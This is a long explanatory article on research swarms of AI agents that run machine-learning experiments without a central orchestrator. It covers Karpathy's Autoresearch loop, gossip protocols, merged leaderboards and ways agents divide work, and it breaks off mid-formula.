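# Research swarms without a central orchestrator: how groups of AI agents run experiments together, and what their results can show

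## The automated research loop and what it means to run it without an orchestrator

A research swarm is a group of AI agents that work on the same research problem at the same time and can use each other's results. Each agent is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, start experiments and read the results. The best-known swarms do machine learning research. Their agents try to make a small model train faster or predict text better, and a computer can run and score such an experiment in minutes.

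Some swarms have an orchestrator, a central agent or program that decides which agent does what. In swarms without one, each agent picks its own next experiment after looking at what the others have found. Interest in swarms without an orchestrator grew in the spring of 2026, after Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released a small program called Autoresearch. Autoresearch runs only one agent, but within days people began building swarms on its loop.

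### One file, one GPU, five minutes

The program in Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three files that matter. `prepare.py` fetches the training text and contains the code that scores a model, and it stays fixed. `train.py` contains the whole model and its training procedure in about 630 lines, and the agent may rewrite any of it. `program.md` is a page of instructions in plain English. It belongs to the human, although Tan reports in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* that Karpathy has said an AI wrote 90% of it.

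The agent reads the instructions and the code, thinks of a change, edits `train.py`, trains a model for five minutes on a single GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing), and reads the score. If the score improved, the agent keeps the change; if not, it restores the previous version. It repeats this about twelve times an hour, or about a hundred times a night. The best version so far is called the champion, and every new experiment starts from it.

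The score is val_bpb (validation bits per byte), which measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The score is the sum of −log₂ *p* over all the tokens, divided by the number of bytes in the text. This is the number of bits per byte that the model would need to store the text, so lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the vocabulary, since a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer tokens, each of them harder to guess.

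Karpathy fixed the training time at five minutes instead of fixing the number of steps, so a bigger model has to make up for its slower training within that time. As he acknowledges, this means results from different machines are not comparable, because a faster GPU processes more text in five minutes. That hardly matters for a lone agent, but it matters a lot for a swarm on mixed hardware. A val_bpb from a data-center chip and one from a laptop reflect different amounts of training, and somebody has to decide how to compare them before the agents can agree on the best result.

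### What Karpathy's own runs found

Published counts of his results differ, mainly because he reported several runs within a few days. *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports 110 code changes in 12 hours. The chart in the public repository, which Tan reproduces, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. VentureBeat reports an overnight session of 126 experiments that lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or just under 3%.

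The bigger numbers come from nanochat, Karpathy's fuller project for training small chat models, which he cut down to make Autoresearch. One snapshot shows 276 experiments and 29 kept changes from an unfinished run on eight H100s (Nvidia data-center GPUs), which Tan quotes Karpathy saying he would leave going. The figures that appeared in news coverage are 700 experiments in two days and 20 improvements, as Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. They come from Karpathy's own post, quoted in notes on the *No Priors Podcast* (2026), where he wrote that he watched the agent as it "worked through ~700 changes autonomously". The snapshot may well show the same run at an earlier point, but this is unclear. If so, the count fell from 29 to about 20 because the later figure includes only changes that held up afterwards, not everything the loop kept at the time. Either way, 20 out of 700 is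 a weak basis for estimating a hit rate.

The *nanochat* project's public leaderboard makes it easier to check whether the 20 improvements were real. The project measures "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight H100s needs to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, an average of 22 tests. Karpathy's agent had worked on a 12-layer model. When he applied its changes to a 24-layer model, the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

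Karpathy also checked whether the gain could be chance. Before the agent's changes, he had trained the same 24-layer model seven times with the same command. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, its CORE scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven were below GPT-2's 0.2565. That range is the noise band, which shows how much the score varies when the same program is run again. With the agent's changes, five identical runs averaged 0.269 with less training, so the changes together raised the average score above this noise band. Inside the loop, however, a single run decides whether each change stays. A warmup (a stretch of gentler learning at the start of training) counted as an improvement in one session but didn't help in a later one. adlrocha's *Auto-research* quotes Karpathy as saying of such cases, "These things are fragile."

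The record may be hard to repeat because, according to the leaderboard, the changes came from "a private version of autoresearch", not from the script that anyone can download.

gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own* goes through Karpathy's list of the changes. The attention mechanism, the part of the model that weighs earlier words against each other, was missing a multiplier, which left attention too diffuse. One set of weights had no regularization, which is normally used to limit overfitting. Karpathy had forgotten to tune the width of the window of earlier words that some layers use. The remaining changes were to the settings of the optimizer, the weight decay schedule and the initial weights. A careful engineer would fix these things on noticing them, and Karpathy did not present them as groundbreaking. He was struck, though, that an agent had found them in code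 he thought he had already tuned well.

The entry just above the 11% improvement on the same leaderboard shows a larger one. In early March, a change of training data suggested by a user named ddudek cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success. The loop's rules limit what an agent can discover. An agent running the public Autoresearch could not have made this change, because the data sits in the file it may not edit.

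Critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, the older practice of letting a program search for good model designs and settings. According to Kahn, he answered that the older searches were far weaker because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. In hopechong's Hacker News thread, *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), he conceded that without more specific instructions the agent falls back on something like hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting numerical settings such as the learning rate. One commenter replied that Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for such tuning, would have found the vast majority of the changes faster, though nobody in the thread had run that comparison.

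Karpathy's second round, which cut the training time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, is better evidence. This time the agent wrote and tested new parts for the model's architecture, and some of them helped. But Karpathy had first added a line to `program.md` telling it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a similar project where people compete to train a small model quickly.

The loop has worked for others. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's template software. After around 120 experiments, Liquid was 53% faster on its benchmarks, and 974 existing tests were there to catch anything the agent broke. The gains can be small even at a much larger scale. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and cut the steps needed to reach a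 target loss from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists the nanochat speed-up under "anecdotes about autonomous contributions", which seems about right for one project whose owner ran the experiment and kept the record.

### From one student to a community

Karpathy regarded the single agent as a starting point. In a post that Blockchain News (2026) dates to 8 March, he wrote that Autoresearch next "has to be asynchronously massively collaborative for agents", like SETI@home, the project that used volunteers' home computers to search radio telescope data for signs of alien life. The aim was to emulate a research community rather than "a single PhD student". He saw Git, the version-control tool in which the agent saves its work, as an obstacle. Git favours one master branch into which all work is eventually merged, whereas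 a research community follows many lines at once and may never merge them.

Giving one agent more hardware does not make it a community. In the experiment discussed in the Hacker News thread, a single agent with 16 GPUs reached the same result in an eighth of the time, which, as a commenter pointed out, makes it half as efficient per GPU. Another commenter, gwern, explained that any experiments that can be run in parallel can also be run in sequence, where each can build on the one before. By that argument, the only reliable benefit of parallel work is that it saves time. A swarm has to show that several agents reading each other's results add something beyond that. Karpathy has tried eight agents at once, and the researchers behind a system called AutoScientists have compared a team of agents with one working alone.

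### Six agents and one training script

Suppose six agents each try to improve their own copy of `train.py`, each using its own GPU of the same type. Together they run about 72 experiments an hour. Early on, agent 2 halves the batch size (the amount of text the model reads between weight updates), and val_bpb drops. According to adlrocha, this change produced the largest single gain in one of Karpathy's sessions. How the group is organized determines which agents receive that finding.

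If the agents are **independent**, only Agent 2 builds on its improvement. The other five carry on from the original script, and any of them may spend five minutes finding the same thing. At the end, a human chooses among the six agents' best scripts. This isn't a swarm by the definition above, because no agent can use another's results. It is still the right baseline for a swarm, because six separate attempts already give six chances of a lucky run without any coordination.

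With an **orchestrator**, agent 2 reports the result to it. The orchestrator makes the new script everyone's starting point and assigns the next jobs. Agent 3 is to try a quarter of the batch size, and agent 4 a new learning rate to go with it. The agents rarely duplicate work if the orchestrator tracks their experiments well. But all six depend on its judgment, and an idea it dismisses gets no GPU time. Gas Town, Steve Yegge's system for writing software with 20 to 30 agents, works similarly. In Tan's description, an agent called the Mayor breaks a request into tasks and worker agents carry them out.

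The third arrangement replaces the orchestrator with a **shared board**, a common store of proposals, results and failures that every agent can read and write. Agent 2 posts its script and score there. Agent 5 reads the board before its next experiment and decides for itself whether to start from the new script or keep trying to improve the old one. The public project autoresearch@home has such a board, which Austin Baggio, one of its makers, calls a "shared memory layer". Karpathy's repository had a crude board almost from the start: his agent posted a report of its overnight session on the public discussion page, with directions for other agents on how to read earlier reports and add their own.

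In the last arrangement, agents have no common place to look for results. Instead they **gossip**, which means each agent passes what it knows to a few peers, who pass it on. Agent 2 tells agents 1 and 4, and agent 4 tells agent 6 a little later. Until the news reaches every agent, the group has more than one champion, and agent 6 may spend a run or two improving a script that agent 2 has already beaten. This wastes runs, but it also keeps the older line of work going somewhat longer, and occasionally that line may turn out to be the better one.

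### Who decides, and where the records are

People call both the shared board and gossip "decentralized", but the word can refer either to who decides what to try next or to where the group keeps its scripts, scores and records of failed attempts. A system can be decentralized in one sense but not the other.

The six agents that share the board make their own decisions, but the board is a single store that somebody controls. If it goes down, the agents can continue, but each works alone again. An orchestrator could instead make all the decisions and hand out every job while each worker keeps its logs on its own disk, so that no single machine holds the full record.

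Hyperspace, a peer-to-peer network whose founder put Autoresearch's loop on it within days of the release, is only partly decentralized. Its agents choose their own experiments and gossip their improvements to one another. But according to adlrocha's step-by-step account of the loop, each agent also saves its full results (the settings, the loss curve and a written report) to its own branch on GitHub, a commercial website for storing code. There is no master branch above these branches, but they all sit on one company's servers. If GitHub went offline, an agent could still learn from its peers that a technique had lowered the loss, but it could not open the full results.

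The second question matters at least as much as the first for judging a swarm's results. With a complete central record, an outsider can count all the experiments, including the failures. A pure gossip system may have no complete copy to count, and because agents mostly pass on what worked, the results an outsider collects will over-represent successes.

A swarm without an orchestrator also has more central direction than the term suggests. Someone has written the task. Karpathy's one added line about modded-nanogpt changed what his agent tried for a whole round, and the same line given to six agents would steer all six without any agent giving an order. The agents usually also share a score and the rule that a better score wins. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) examined 139 public repositories of AI research software, gathered largely from existing lists.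 Of the 92 that compare candidates, 85 do so on a single strict number. Such a number does part of an orchestrator's job, because every agent uses it to choose which results to build on.

Finally, a program has to start the agents, because a language model does nothing until it is called. The simplest such program, which predates Autoresearch, is a single line of shell code by the developer Geoffrey Huntley. It gives a coding agent instructions, waits for it to stop, and then gives it the same instructions again. Hyperspace's agents start a new cycle every 30 seconds. These programs aren't orchestrators, because they don't choose experiments, but anyone who can stop such a program can stop the agents that depend on it.

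## How findings spread: gossip, shared boards and merged leaderboards

Without an orchestrator to pass results around, a swarm needs another way to get each finding to the agents that could use it. The methods for this are much older than language models. Gossip and much of the mathematics of how fast it spreads information go back to database work at Xerox in the 1980s.

### How gossip works

Xerox's Clearinghouse directory translated names into machine addresses across the company's worldwide network. Several hundred servers held copies of parts of it, and a change on one server had to reach every other server with a copy of that part. At first, the server mailed the change to all of them. Because mail sometimes went missing, the servers also compared copies in pairs at night, and if two disagreed, they mailed the correct value to all of those servers again. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated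 Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) reports that this could add 90,000 messages a night for a part of the directory with copies at 300 sites. The network couldn't carry that many, and mail, file transfer and name lookup all broke down.

Their alternative was to let each update spread like a rumor. Every so often, a server contacts another at random. It can send the updates it has (**push**), request the ones it lacks (**pull**), or do both (**push-pull**).

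The same procedure works for research agents. In the push version, every agent that has a certain result sends it to one other agent at random in each round. Early on, nearly every message reaches an agent that lacks the result, so the number of informed agents roughly doubles each round, and this phase lasts about log₂ *n* rounds among *n* agents. The last few agents take longer to reach because the senders don't know which agents still lack the result. Once nearly all *n* agents are sending, the chance that every one of them misses a particular agent is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37%. Each round therefore leaves about 37% of the remaining agents uninformed, and it takes another ln *n* rounds or so to reach the last one.

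The total is about log₂ *n* + ln *n* rounds, or 16.9 for 1,000 participants. Demers and colleagues simulated a close variant, in which the last of 1,000 sites received the news after about 17 rounds. Doubling the size of the swarm adds fewer than two rounds because both terms are logarithms.

News spreads in fewer rounds when each agent contacts more peers per round. *Optimal epidemic dissemination* (2017) gives the general formula, which the mathematician Boris Pittel proved. With *f* peers per round, news takes about log₍f+1₎ *n* + (ln *n*)/*f* rounds to reach all *n* agents. For 64 agents, that is about ten rounds with one peer, between four and five with three peers, and about three with six. However, contacting more peers also means that more of the messages go to agents that already have the news.

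Pull is much better than push at reaching the last uninformed agents. An uninformed agent stays uninformed only if the agent it asks is uninformed too, so if 10% lack the news in one round, about 1% lack it in the next and 0.01% in the one after. With push, the same 10% would fall to about 4% and then 1.6%. However, pull keeps agents asking even when nobody has anything new. That would hardly matter in a busy swarm. If 64 agents each finish an experiment every five minutes, a new result appears about every five seconds.

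Push also needs a rule for when to stop. In rumor mongering, as Demers and colleagues call it, a server stops passing on an item after a set number of contacts with servers that already had it. In their simulations with 1,000 servers, stopping after one such contact left 18% of the servers without the item. Stopping after five left 0.12% without it and took fewer than seven messages per server. No such limit guarantees that every server gets the item, so they added an occasional **reconciliation** (which they call anti-entropy), in which two servers compare their complete records and repair every difference. This is slow and resource-intensive, but it eventually delivers everything. The servers can reduce the work by first exchanging recent changes and updating their records, then comparing checksums, which are short numbers each server computes from its whole record. They only need to go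 through the full records if the checksums differ.

Real agents don't work in synchronized rounds, but *How asynchrony affects rumor spreading time* proves that push-pull is asymptotically no slower without them, when each participant contacts others at its own random times.

### When the agents read

Suppose 64 agents run five-minute experiments, and one of them finds a better training script. With one-peer push, the news takes about ten rounds to reach everyone. If a small program on each agent's machine gossips every ten seconds, even during training, it reaches everyone in under two minutes, less than the length of one experiment.

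If the agents gossip only between experiments, each round takes five minutes instead of ten seconds. Ten rounds then take 50 minutes, and about 640 experiments start before the news reaches everyone. Under the same model of random contacts, agents that haven't yet received the news start about 320 of them.

A shared board makes a result available to everyone as soon as it is posted, but it only helps agents that check it. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that the agents start their experiments at staggered times. It leaves out the 63 experiments already running when the finding is made, since none of the arrangements can help those.

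| How news travels | When agents read it | Experiments started without the news |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip every ten seconds | Before each experiment | About 11 |
| Gossip between experiments | Before each experiment | About 320 |
| Shared board | Before each experiment | 0 |
| Shared board | Before every tenth experiment | About 280 |

How often agents exchange and read findings matters much more here than whether they use gossip or a board. Agents waste 11 experiments with fast gossip and none with a board, but a board they seldom read is almost as bad as the slowest gossip.

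Research systems differ widely in how often agents read each other's work. *Athanor* (2026) presents a team of agents that works on improving already trained language models. Each agent reads the shared record, including its teammates' entries, before every step. It doesn't wait for the jobs it starts to finish, so it can reread the record while they run. The agents in Donaghy and Rastogi's *DEI* (2026) read far less often. Four language models wrote programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer memory. Each model worked alone for a round of 62 calls, then sent its best program to the others and looked at what they had sent.

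Their experiment also shows that timely messages can be of little use. When all four agents ran on the same model, only 9% to 35% of the programs an agent received were of a kind it didn't already have, depending on the model. With four different models, the share was 42% to 48%. All the setups had the same total number of model calls, yet the four identical agents together found slightly fewer of the possible kinds of program than one agent working alone (59% against 63%). The mixed group found 81%. Donaghy and Rastogi did not test a shared board, so their result concerns which agents communicate and is little help in deciding how they should do it.

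### GossipSub

Hyperspace, the peer-to-peer network of volunteers' machines, uses a gossip protocol called GossipSub. Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues (*GossipSub*, 2020) designed it for blockchains, where a late message can split the network into groups with different records. It combines push and pull so that most messages arrive almost at once.

Each agent keeps a small set of close peers. The ideal number is six, according to *What is Publish/Subscribe*, a guide to libp2p, the networking library that contains the protocol. When an agent publishes a result, it immediately sends the full message to these peers, and they forward it to their own close peers. Up to six agents have the result after the first step, and up to 36 after the second. In a swarm of 64, the third step usually reaches the rest.

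Every second, each agent also picks six of its other connections at random and sends them a list of the messages it has recently seen, without their contents. A recipient can then ask for any message it missed. This recovers messages lost on the fast route, and the lists are small enough to send often.

The agents also remember which messages they have seen, so each forwards a message only once. This stops a message from circulating forever, but many duplicates remain. If the first agent sends six copies and each of the other 63 forwards the message to its five remaining close peers, the swarm sends 321 copies to inform 63 agents. For an experiment report of a few kilobytes, this uses trivial resources compared with five minutes of GPU time. Duplication was a more serious problem for blockchains, which carry a constant stream of transactions.

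GossipSub defends against hostile participants by having each agent score its peers on measures such as how promptly they deliver messages, and drop those that score badly. Agents keep these scores private because colluding peers might exploit a shared reputation system. In tests with 1,000 honest participants and 4,000 hostile ones, the protocol withstood every attack that Vyzovitis and colleagues tried, but these attacks were meant to delay or block messages. The application supplies the rules for deciding whether a message is valid, and a rule that checks only the format of an experiment report will accept a well-formed report with a false score.

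### Merging two leaderboards

Gossip gets results to every agent, but in different orders and sometimes more than once. If each agent keeps its own copy of a leaderboard, the copies must still end up the same. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure with a merge rule that ensures this. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) credits Shapiro and colleagues with working out the theory in 2011.

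One simple rule for merging two copies of a leaderboard of val_bpb scores, where lower is better, is to keep each agent's lowest score from either copy.

| | First copy | Second copy | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.981 |
| Agent 2 | 0.979 | – | 0.979 |
| Agent 3 | – | 0.976 | 0.976 |

Merging two copies of a leaderboard keeps the lower number, so it doesn't matter which copy is merged into which. With three copies, any two can be merged first with the same result. Merging an old copy again changes nothing. Gossip requires these three properties because nobody controls the order of messages or how often they arrive.

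Some merge rules give the wrong result when the same copy of a leaderboard arrives twice. For example, if the leaderboard shows the total number of experiments and merging adds the two totals together, a repeated copy counts those experiments twice. The usual solution is to store a separate count for each agent, keep the higher of the two counts for each agent when merging, and add the counts up only for display.

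Hyperspace uses GossipSub for gossip and a CRDT for its leaderboards. Hyperspace's *AGI*, the front page of its code repository, gives delays of about one second for gossip, two minutes for the leaderboard and five minutes for the GitHub archive. An agent that joins late can read the whole leaderboard when it connects, without catching up on old messages.

A merge rule guarantees that the agents will agree, but they may agree on a false result. Suppose agent 3 got its 0.976 by accidentally training on the text used for scoring. Because the merge works as intended, every copy of the leaderboard will soon show 0.976 in first place. A rule that keeps the best score also favors lucky runs. Hyperspace's published snapshots of its leaderboards carry the warning "No statistical significance testing."

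Withdrawing a false score is harder than posting one. If agent 3 deletes its entry, the next copy that arrives will still contain 0.976, and the merge will put it back. Demers and colleagues had the same problem with deleted directory entries. They replaced each deleted entry with a "death certificate", a dated notice that spreads the same way entries do and cancels old copies. Servers eventually have to delete the certificates to save space, perhaps after 30 days, and a server that has been offline for longer can then bring the deleted entry back. To make this less likely, Demers and colleagues had a few servers keep each certificate for much longer and send it out again if the old entry reappeared. A swarm on volunteers' laptops would need something similar, because laptops often disconnect and return.

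Pugachev's experiments offer some evidence that agreement between agents doesn't guarantee correct work. Up to five agents wrote parts of the same web application in a shared document, and a CRDT merged their edits. No merge failed in 600 runs, half of which had agents working in parallel. But Pugachev inspected a sample of 60 runs by hand and found that some of the merged code contradicted itself, for instance by declaring the same thing twice. Pugachev puts the rate of such contradictions at 5–10%, but in the same passage gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures are inconsistent unless they count different things, so the true rate is uncertain.

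The agents in this experiment exchanged their edits through a central server. A CRDT lets copies merge equally well with or without a central authority, so using a CRDT doesn't make a system decentralized.

A leaderboard CRDT also merges only scores, not the programs that produced them. This matters if a swarm splits into groups that lose contact for a while. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports a run in which six agents worked without seeing each other's results. The agents that made progress followed such different paths that the improvements in their best programs were incompatible and could not be combined. If two such groups reconnected, their leaderboards would merge in seconds, but somebody would still have to choose between the programs or work out how to join them.

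### The case for gossip among language-model agents

*A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2025) makes the most detailed case for gossip between language-model agents, building on an earlier proposal in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025). It starts from the limits of the protocols that most agents use now, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent. These work by request and reply, so an agent has to know whom to ask and what to ask for, and it won't ask about a problem it doesn't know exists.

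They would keep these protocols for instructions and tool use, and run gossip underneath to spread general awareness of tasks, workloads and failures. In their example of a factory with four agents, the quality inspector notices a rise in defects at one workstation and tells a random peer, which passes it on. The assembly arm slows down, the agent that moves materials sends parts elsewhere, and the planner postpones work that depends on the faulty station. No agent has to know in advance which others will need the information. This also applies to research, where an agent working on the optimizer may not realize that another agent's change to the batch size affects its work.

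Khan and colleagues list **stale context** among several problems they haven't solved. They worry mainly about robots and other systems where conditions change quickly, but research results go stale too. "A learning rate of 0.04 works best" may be true when an agent sends it and false an hour later, after the swarm has adopted a different batch size. To notice this, the reader needs to know which version of the program the claim was about, as well as when it was sent.

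Another problem is **relevance**. If agents pass on everything, useful messages get lost among the rest, and repeated summarizing and merging can blur a message's original meaning. Khan and colleagues suggest filtering by importance and relevance. This is fairly easy in their factory, where a serious defect matters more than a routine battery reading. In research, it is harder to predict which failed experiments will matter.

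The third is **trust**. Gossip spreads a false statement as efficiently as a true one, and there is no authoritative copy to check it against. Khan and colleagues propose digital signatures, reputation scores, and a rule that agents act on news only after several independent peers have reported it. Signatures prove who sent a message, but an honest agent can sign a mistaken result. The rule about several peers is weak for experiments because three peers who report the same score in a gossip network have very likely all received it from the same original run. An agent that wants confirmation has to run the experiment again.

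Their mathematical argument is also weaker than it looks. They define a measure of how much the agents' knowledge differs and assume that each round of gossip reduces it by a fixed fraction. This assumes the conclusion that the differences shrink toward zero. The assumption is reasonable for simple numbers with a good merge rule, but it would need to be tested for written interpretations of an experiment.

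Khan and colleagues argue for this design but have not tested it. They mention results in their introduction, but in the section on experiments they say that they report none. Instead, they describe two simulations for others to run, one with five factory machines and one with ten rescue robots, neither of which involves research.

### Choosing between gossip and a board

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of search and rescue rather than research. In *Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026), simulated drones searched for shipwreck survivors using several ways of communicating, including a shared board and a central agent that advised them all. In the paper's own method, each drone sent its plans to a few peers whose needs or information matched its own. When large numbers of drones failed permanently, teams with peer messages kept 73.6% of their normal reward,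 compared with 58.3% for teams with a board and 38.8% for teams with a central agent.

This is encouraging for peer-to-peer communication, but it doesn't show that gossip would do as well. Gossip picks recipients at random, while Proxifield ranks all possible pairs of drones by how well they match, which requires a program that can see every drone's plans. On a separate test where agents had to pool scattered clues, the board beat Proxifield with a smaller language model but lost to it with a larger one, so results may depend on the model as much as on the method.

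For research swarms, the choice has to rest mostly on how the two designs work.

A board is a single point of failure, although its owner can reduce the risk by keeping backups. A gossip network can lose almost any agent and keep working, but it may still depend on central machines to let new agents join. libp2p leaves it to the application to find a new agent's first peers, and Hyperspace uses six fixed machines for this. If all six went down, agents already in contact could keep gossiping, but a new agent that relied on those machines couldn't join.

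**Delay.** A board is only seconds faster, which is negligible when an experiment takes five minutes but could matter if experiments took seconds.

Sharing a result through a board takes one upload, plus one download for each agent that wants it. One-peer push takes about 260 messages over ten rounds to inform 64 agents, about four times as many as necessary. The extra messages matter little for text, but trained models can run to gigabytes. For those, agents would do better to gossip a short description and let interested agents fetch the file.

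Context length limits the sharing of results much more than network traffic does. In eight hours, 64 agents produce about 6,100 results. At 100 tokens per result, an agent that read all of them would read more than 600,000 tokens before each new experiment. Gossip doesn't solve this, because it is designed to bring every result to every agent. Either design needs a way to select which results each agent reads.

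In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents shared a file system over about 10,000 experiments. The system showed each agent only a leaderboard and the most recent configurations, and filtered out near-duplicates among the new proposals. This gives agents less to read, but they may repeat an old failure that is no longer shown. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes a system with an orchestrator, in which agents can look up evidence in a shared store, while a separate set of rules controls which agents receive one another's summaries and reports. A swarm without an orchestrator could borrow this idea, letting agents check another agent's raw results without first reading its interpretation of them.

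A shared board's clearest advantage over gossip is that it is easier to audit. To understand why an agent chose an experiment, an investigator needs to know what the agent had read by then. A board with a dated log makes this easy to reconstruct. With gossip, each agent receives a different set of messages in a different order, so the investigator needs a separate log from every machine. Khan and colleagues themselves list work that must be auditable among the things gossip does badly.

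In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how one agent's small error can pass through other agents until its origin is hard to find. One remedy is to attach a history to each result. According to AI Engineer's *Hyperspace*, the network's co-founder Varun Mathur has proposed a record that links every experiment to the earlier work it builds on, along with its settings and scores. Anyone who found a faulty result could then trace the experiments built on it, even if their results had spread by gossip.

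## How agents divide the work without a planner

Agents that run on the same language model and read the same record tend to choose the same next experiment. They can therefore waste much of their time on duplicate work, even when they share results quickly.

Suppose ten agents each pick one of the same twenty ideas at random, without knowing what the others are picking. The chance that all ten miss a particular idea is (19/20)¹⁰, or about 60%. On average they leave about twelve ideas untried and cover eight, so about two of the ten experiments are duplicates.

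In practice, agents favor some ideas over others, which increases the overlap. If four of the twenty ideas get 80% of the choices, ten agents cover only about 5.5 ideas on average. Twenty agents cover about 7.5, so most of the extra experiments are duplicates.

Duplicate experiments can be useful because they show how much a score varies by chance. But agents that don't know they are repeating each other will probably record their results as separate discoveries rather than repeated measurements of the same one.

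Real agents also duplicate work when they can't see each other's results. In the *AutoScientists* run without shared results, five of the six agents found the same first improvement within two experiments, and duplicated work used about a third of the budget.

Agents running the same model can also settle on different approaches and get stuck in them. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, gave one programming problem to eight independent agents, whose best scores ranged from 68 to 100. The researchers had a language model judge which submissions took similar approaches, and made a map from its judgments. The submissions fell into five clusters, which they call "idea basins", and each agent mostly stayed in one. The exact number means little, because their clustering method takes the number of clusters as an input. But some agents spent most of their budget refining a poor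 approach while others had found a better one.

### Claims and dead-end registers

The most direct way for agents to avoid duplicate work is to claim an idea before working on it. An agent posts a note that it is about to try, say, cutting the batch size to a quarter, and the others choose something else. Claims need an expiry time, or an agent that crashed would block its idea forever. Ten minutes might suit a five-minute experiment. With a much shorter limit, a second agent could start the same work before the first had finished.

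Claiming a task doesn't always keep other agents from working on it. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a run of CORAL, a system whose agents choose their own experiments and share notes. Two agents rewriting a software library in assembly language built the same feature from the same version of the program and got the same score. One then posted a note claiming the next feature, but the other worked on that feature as well.

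Two agents may run the same experiment if one checks the notes just before the other's claim appears. A shared board can prevent this by checking for earlier claims and recording the new one in a single step, so that it accepts only the first claim on each idea. A gossip network has no single place where all claims arrive, so two agents may claim the same idea and find out later. They can still settle the conflict without a planner if every agent follows the same rule, such as "the earlier claim wins". If news of a claim reaches everyone in under two minutes, as with gossip every ten seconds among 64 agents, the losing agent can abandon its five-minute run before it ends, but only if its machine checks for messages during training.

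Two agents may also claim the same experiment in different words, such as "halve the batch size" and "use 262,144 tokens per step", and a program that only compares text won't detect the overlap. A broad claim such as "the optimizer" avoids this, but it keeps all the other agents out of that area.

A claim covers work in progress. Once an idea has failed, agents can list it in a **dead-end register**, like the one *AutoScientists* uses. The register can't prevent two agents from trying the same bad idea at the same time, because agents list an idea only after it fails.

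It can also list good ideas as failures. Suppose a change really lowers val_bpb by 0.001, and the measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.001. About one run in six will then show no improvement, and the swarm may drop the idea for good. A programming error can also make a good idea look like a failure. Zhang and colleagues' own system, which does have a planner, therefore separates ideas that ran properly and didn't help from runs that crashed or gave incorrect output. Each entry should also name the champion on which the idea failed, because a failure, like any other result, may not hold for a later champion.

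### Critique, roles and fresh starts

Agents can also criticize a proposal before anyone runs it, as they do in *AutoScientists*. This uses tokens instead of GPU time, so it is most useful when experiments are long. But discussion can remove unusual ideas along with bad ones. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) cites findings that deliberating agents drift toward a compromise that holds back the best member, and that debating agents adopt a majority view even when it is wrong. Letting the proposer go ahead despite criticism would reduce this risk but would also let through more bad experiments.

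With fixed roles, one agent works on the optimizer, another on the architecture, and so on. Agents with clearly separate roles rarely duplicate each other's work, even if they never communicate. But whoever defines the roles does some of a planner's job in advance, without knowing where the improvements will be. If most of the improvements turn out to be in the optimizer, only one agent is looking for them. Some changes also involve more than one role, as when a new batch size needs a new learning rate. Agents that choose their own roles can move to more promising areas, but several may choose the same role and duplicate each other's work.

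A looser option is to give each agent a different starting direction and then let it follow its own results, as Anthropic did with nine parallel agents. In the example with twenty ideas, ten agents that each started with a different idea would have no duplicates in the first round. They might still converge on the same ideas later, after reading about the same successes.

None of this helps an agent that has settled on a poor approach. In one CORAL run on a GPU program, Zhang and colleagues found that the last improvement came 231 million tokens into a budget of one billion. The agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them didn't help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

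Cai and colleagues tested a remedy for this. At one third and two thirds of the budget, a program makes four copies of the agent's files and starts an agent with an empty chat history on each. After a while, it continues with the copy that has the highest score. The method also begins with four agents. Across 13 tasks, the method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one uninterrupted agent and 0.54 for the best of four independent agents with the same total budget.

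On 11 of these tasks, clearing the chat history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, making copies alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. A swarm could easily adopt history clearing, since each agent's own machine can do it without coordination.

### AgentCue

All these methods become harder to use as the board fills up. *AgentCue* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Agensh, a system with up to 1,024 agents, where reading the shared record directly returns only the latest 2,000 entries and agents have to search for anything older. Reading more can also make results worse. Zhang and colleagues let their agents read the full record and each other's current programs while optimizing code for a simulated processor. Their only full-length run with this access ended at 1,336 processor cycles, while three runs without it averaged 1,112 (fewer is better).

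AgentCue gives agents a statistical summary to read before they search the board. A program counts how often each agent has done each type of work, and how often each pair of agents has used or reviewed one another's results. It then fits a model to the counts. For agent *i* and task type *k*, the model's expected count θ is given by

log θ = βᵢ + γₖ + zᵢ · wₖ

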